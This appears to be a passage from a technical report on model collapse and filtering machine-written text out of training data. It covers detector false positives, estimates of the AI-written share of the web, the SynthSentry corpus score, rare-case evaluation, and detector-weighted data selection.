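Even the weaker detector helps considerably in theory. In Turgeman and Tirer's Gaussian pool, the squared error would eventually be 3.3 times that of an all-real pool if 35 percent of the data were generated, 1.6 times at 18 percent and 1.06 times at 2.7 percent.

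The estimates converge even when real and generated data aren't separated, but detection matters most when most of the data is generated. A detector that catches 72 percent of generated samples and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of real ones would lower the generated share from 90 percent to about 73 percent. Halving the squared error would then take about 3.5 times as much data, instead of 32 times as much. These figures hold only if the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the samples' content, which is unlikely for text.

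Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cutoff so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of human text in a benchmark. They then ran it on web pages from 2019 to 2021, when almost no pages contained model output. It flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of those that combined English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them.

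About a quarter of the web pages in the study are bilingual, so a developer who filtered at this cutoff would lose a substantial amount of genuine text. The developer might not notice the loss of a rarer kind of writing. If a dialect makes up one in 1,000 human documents and the detector wrongly flags 30 percent of the documents in that dialect, the overall false-positive rate rises by only 0.03 percentage points. The filter still removes nearly a third of the dialect, even though it was meant to prevent this kind of loss of rare text. Myakala and colleagues say that writing by non-native speakers and plain-language material are also likely to be wrongly flagged, though their own tests included neither.

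Requiring two detectors to agree protects more human text but lets more machine text through. Open Pangram and Binoculars agreed in flagging only 0.3 percent of the older English and bilingual pages. They would agree in flagging about 58 percent of machine text, an estimate based on their separate catch rates on RAID and the 0.27 correlation between their misses. If a corpus were 35 percent machine-written, about 18 percent of the kept data would still be machine-written.

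### How much of the web is machine-written

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. The researchers sampled 10,000 pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and scored them with Open Pangram. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35 percent. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. These make up about 10 to 15 percent of a sample and may differ from the rest.

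To check the detector, Open Pangram, Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through a commercial model, Pangram 3.3. The two models gave the same label to 96 percent of the pages, but they would match on about 90 percent by chance because both classify most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Open Pangram also flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT as AI-generated.

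Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24 percent for August 2026 covers all languages and corrects for detector errors. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

With s at 72 percent and f at 4.5 percent, a flagged share of 20 percent implies a true share of 23 percent, while a flagged share of 10 percent implies only 8 percent. The full model estimates the error rates separately for different kinds of page and includes their uncertainty in the result, giving a 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent.

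| Estimate | Pages counted | Date | Machine-written or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a crawl | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, same minimum | August 2026 | 32.8% |
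| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |

The widest gap between estimates is for English pages, where Pew reported 10 percent and Visokay and colleagues reported 32.8 percent, using the same detector and the same archive a month apart. Pew gave the raw share of pages flagged, without adjusting for machine text that the detector missed. Its settings were probably stricter too, since they flagged fewer of the older pages. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text, which make up about 42 percent of the archive. If those pages contained no machine writing, including them would lower 32.8 percent to roughly 19. These differences could plausibly explain most of the gap, but nobody has run both methods on the same pages.

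Dolezal and colleagues measured the share of AI-generated text on new pages. They took the earliest saved copy of each site in the Internet Archive, over 33 months from August 2022, and scored its longest paragraph with Pangram v3. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, they chose that detector because it did best in their own robustness tests. A crawl also contains years of older pages, so its share of generated text should be lower.

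All these estimates rely mainly on Pangram's detectors, so their agreement at 35 percent isn't independent confirmation. Visokay and colleagues added Binoculars for English and bilingual pages but had no comparable check for other languages.

The machine-written share also varies by type of site. Visokay and colleagues put it at 29.5 percent for .com pages and about 6 percent for .edu and .gov. It was 11.6 percent on the sites with the most important incoming links and 27.5 percent on the least connected ones. A developer could lower the share in its training data without a detector by favouring well-connected sites. But the least connected sites are those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, which probably contain much of the web's unusual material.

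Dolezal and colleagues also looked for damage in the text itself. The average similarity in meaning was 33 percent higher among machine-written sites than among the others. The researchers found no significant link between the monthly share of machine text and the rate of false statements, but with only 33 monthly samples, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Scoring a whole corpus with SynthSentry

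A developer who only needs to decide whether to use a corpus doesn't have to classify every document. SynthSentry, the tool that Myakala and colleagues built, compares the statistics of a corpus with those of text known to predate widespread use of language models:

1. For each document, it measures the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly the frequencies of short phrases fall from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Machine text should have less variety, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement.
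2. It averages each measure over the corpus after dropping the most extreme documents, which gives a list of three numbers, x.
3. It computes the distance of x from the reference text's average μ, using the reference text's covariance matrix Σ:

s = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

4. It compares s with a threshold that only a chosen share of clean samples, such as 5 percent, would exceed.
5. If the corpus fails, it scores smaller pieces and removes the worst ones until the rest passes.

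The matrix Σ puts the three measures on a common scale and avoids counting the same change twice when two of them normally move together. Dropping extreme documents protects the average from a few malformed pages, but it could also hide a small amount of contamination. Myakala and colleagues planned to test this but have not reported doing so.

In 36 small test corpora, the score's rank correlation with the machine-written share was 0.930. Vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.969, but the test was easy for it because the "machine" text consisted of repetitive templates the researchers wrote by hand. With text from actual language models, a generated document scored higher than a clean one 82 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the generator. These figures come from 12 documents of each kind and two random seeds, so the differences between generators may well be due to chance.

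The most useful result is that the false-positive rate depended heavily on which documents were used to set the threshold. A threshold set from the same 15 documents that supplied μ and Σ wrongly flagged 21 percent of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical text instead of the intended 5 percent. With a separate pool of 100 clean documents, the rate was between 4.4 and 6.7 percent in all six domains tested. Most of those domains were also template text, so real legal or clinical writing could give different rates.

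Removing the worst pieces of a corpus has not yet been shown to help. The researchers mixed eight invented facts into a corpus that was 70 percent machine text and trained a small model on what remained after pruning. The model already recalled nearly all the facts without pruning, which left little room to improve recall. When they removed 75 percent of the corpus, recall fell from 100 to 75 percent in one test and from 87.5 to 62.5 percent in the other, because pruning had begun to delete the facts.

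SynthSentry is also slow. On a single processor core, scoring a billion tokens would take roughly 150 to 290 days, almost all of it spent running the three language models. Graphics processors would be much faster, but the researchers had none to test. They also did no repeated training, so they couldn't tell whether the score rises with the number of generations.

### Text from before late 2022

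Archives from before ChatGPT are the obvious source of the reference text. Common Crawl goes back to 2008. Visokay and colleagues used 30 of its snapshots, from January 2019 to the end of 2021, to measure false positives. To check that these pages were free of model output, they ran 20,100 of them through the commercial detector Pangram 4, which flagged two.

An old archive can also supply training data, but it lacks later events, medicines, software and slang. It also contains older machine output, such as automatic translations and articles that bots wrote for small Wikipedias. Some fields may have too little archived data. Myakala and colleagues warn that a large enough sample may not exist for clinical text or a company's internal documents.

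Older text may also become a worse guide to how people write now. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes became about twice as common on web pages between 2023 and 2026. Most of that increase may come from models, but people who read a lot of machine text may also pick up its habits. If they do, a detector calibrated on writing from 2021 would wrongly flag more human text than expected. Visokay and colleagues allow for this change in their statistical model, but they have no recent pages of known authorship to measure it with.

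### Tests for lost rare cases

Average loss can improve while a model gets much worse at rare cases. Suppose one test item in 1,000 concerns a rare disease. If the loss on those items rises from 3 to 10 while the loss on all others falls by 0.01, the average falls by about 0.003. A random test set of 1,000 items would contain only about one such case, so a developer has to collect rare cases deliberately and report their loss separately. Xie and Hu note that performance on rare entities deteriorates early in repeated training, so a decline there is a useful warning.

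Researchers can also count how often a generator produces something. If it should appear once in 1,000 outputs, there is only a 5 percent chance of not seeing it in 3,000, so its absence is good evidence that the model now produces it too rarely.

General measures of diversity are easier to compute but can move in the wrong direction. Drayson and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on text from the previous generation. The table shows results for the first generation, which was trained on human text, and for the one nine generations later. Diversity here measures how rarely a text repeats its own phrases, and MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones, with 100 as the best score.

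| Model and sampling method | Perplexity | Diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | – | 88.8 | 100 |
| GPT-2, unmodified probabilities | 29.3 → 58.6 | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.2 → 7.2 |
| GPT-2, likely tokens slightly favoured | 29.2 → 44.6 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 94.2 → 22.7 |
| SmolLM2, unmodified probabilities | 13.4 → 14.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 91.3 → 83.8 |
| SmolLM2, likely tokens slightly favoured | 13.4 → 23.7 | 83.0 → 24.4 | 91.5 → 21.7 |

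Diversity should be close to the human value, not as high as possible, because incoherent text seldom repeats itself. GPT-2's diversity rose to nearly 100 when it sampled from its unmodified probabilities, but its text had become incoherent. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed most of the damage to SmolLM2. When it slightly favoured likely tokens, its accuracy at predicting the next token of real text fell only from 47.9 to 46.4 percent, but its own writing became highly repetitive.

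Developers can learn even less about factual accuracy from fluency. In Keisha and colleagues' experiment, for example, some answers were confident but wrong. To test accuracy, developers need questions with correct answers obtained from outside the model.

### Tests made from generated data

If the test answers come from a model, the test can hide the errors it should reveal. In the valley example, a student that repeats the first model's estimate of minus two shows no error when the test also uses that model's estimates. A better student that predicts the actual minus eight appears to be six degrees wrong, so anyone using this test to choose between the two would choose the worse one.

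Generated test questions are also unlikely to cover rare cases that the model writing them has lost. Tests of detectors can similarly miss failures when the test text comes from the same source as the training data. Open Pangram scored almost perfectly on text from the collection that had supplied its training data. When Visokay and colleagues excluded that collection, its average catch rate for fully machine-written English text fell from 89.9 to 72.5 percent. They calculate that leaving the collection in would have understated the machine-written share of the web by about a fifth.

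Zhang and Chen avoided this in their gene study by measuring every result against real labels they had held back. They also fitted each final model twice, once with real training labels and once with generated ones. The first fit showed how much harm came from choosing the wrong inputs, and the second also included the harm from the generated labels.

For language models, suitable test data is hard to find. Text from before late 2022 is almost certainly human, but new models have probably trained on it. More recent text that a new model hasn't seen may be another model's output. Developers can make new observations for testing by taking measurements, running new programs, or collecting writing from people whose work they can watch. The AITDNA collection of co-written texts, which Visokay and colleagues used to compare detectors, records which tokens each author took from a model. Learned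 simulators need real trials for the same reason.

### Training with a detector's scores

Drayson and colleagues used their detector to choose training data without making a hard decision about each document. If the detector gives document i a probability qᵢ of being machine-written, its chance of selection is proportional to

(1 − qᵢ)ᵇ

With b = 1, a document with q = 0.5 is five times as likely to enter the training set as one with q = 0.9, and with b = 3 it is 125 times as likely. Documents were drawn with replacement until the new set was 50 percent larger than the original pool, and no document was used more than ten times.

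They tested this on GPT-2 and SmolLM2 with three mixtures of human and generated text. After the last generation, perplexity was between 1.5 and 25.7 percent lower than after training on the whole pool. With equal amounts of human and generated text, the weighted models did better than models trained on the human text alone. Some of that advantage may come from extra training, since the weighted sets were larger.

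However, in 3 of the 12 comparisons, the weighted models' output was less similar to human text, as measured by MAUVE. The models were also small, and the researchers fine-tuned them instead of training them from scratch. The detector's task may also have been unusually easy, because the unweighted models' text became more detectable as it got worse. Fluent text from a current model would be harder to detect, and any text the detector missed could still carry hidden preferences like those in the number lists.

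Other methods try to reduce the influence of machine text without a separate detector. The modified loss in *ForTIFAI* ignores highly predictable tokens, and it let models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. Like a detector, it can wrongly discount human writing, probably formulaic legal or technical text most of all.

Selection can also cause collapse when the standard for acceptable data is too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examines organisations that have little data and can't share it, so each one judges generated samples against its own small collection. The samples that pass resemble that collection, and the paper shows that diversity shrinks toward collapse over repeated rounds. If a hospital accepted only synthetic records similar to those of its own patients, the kinds of patient it rarely sees would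 gradually disappear from the synthetic data.
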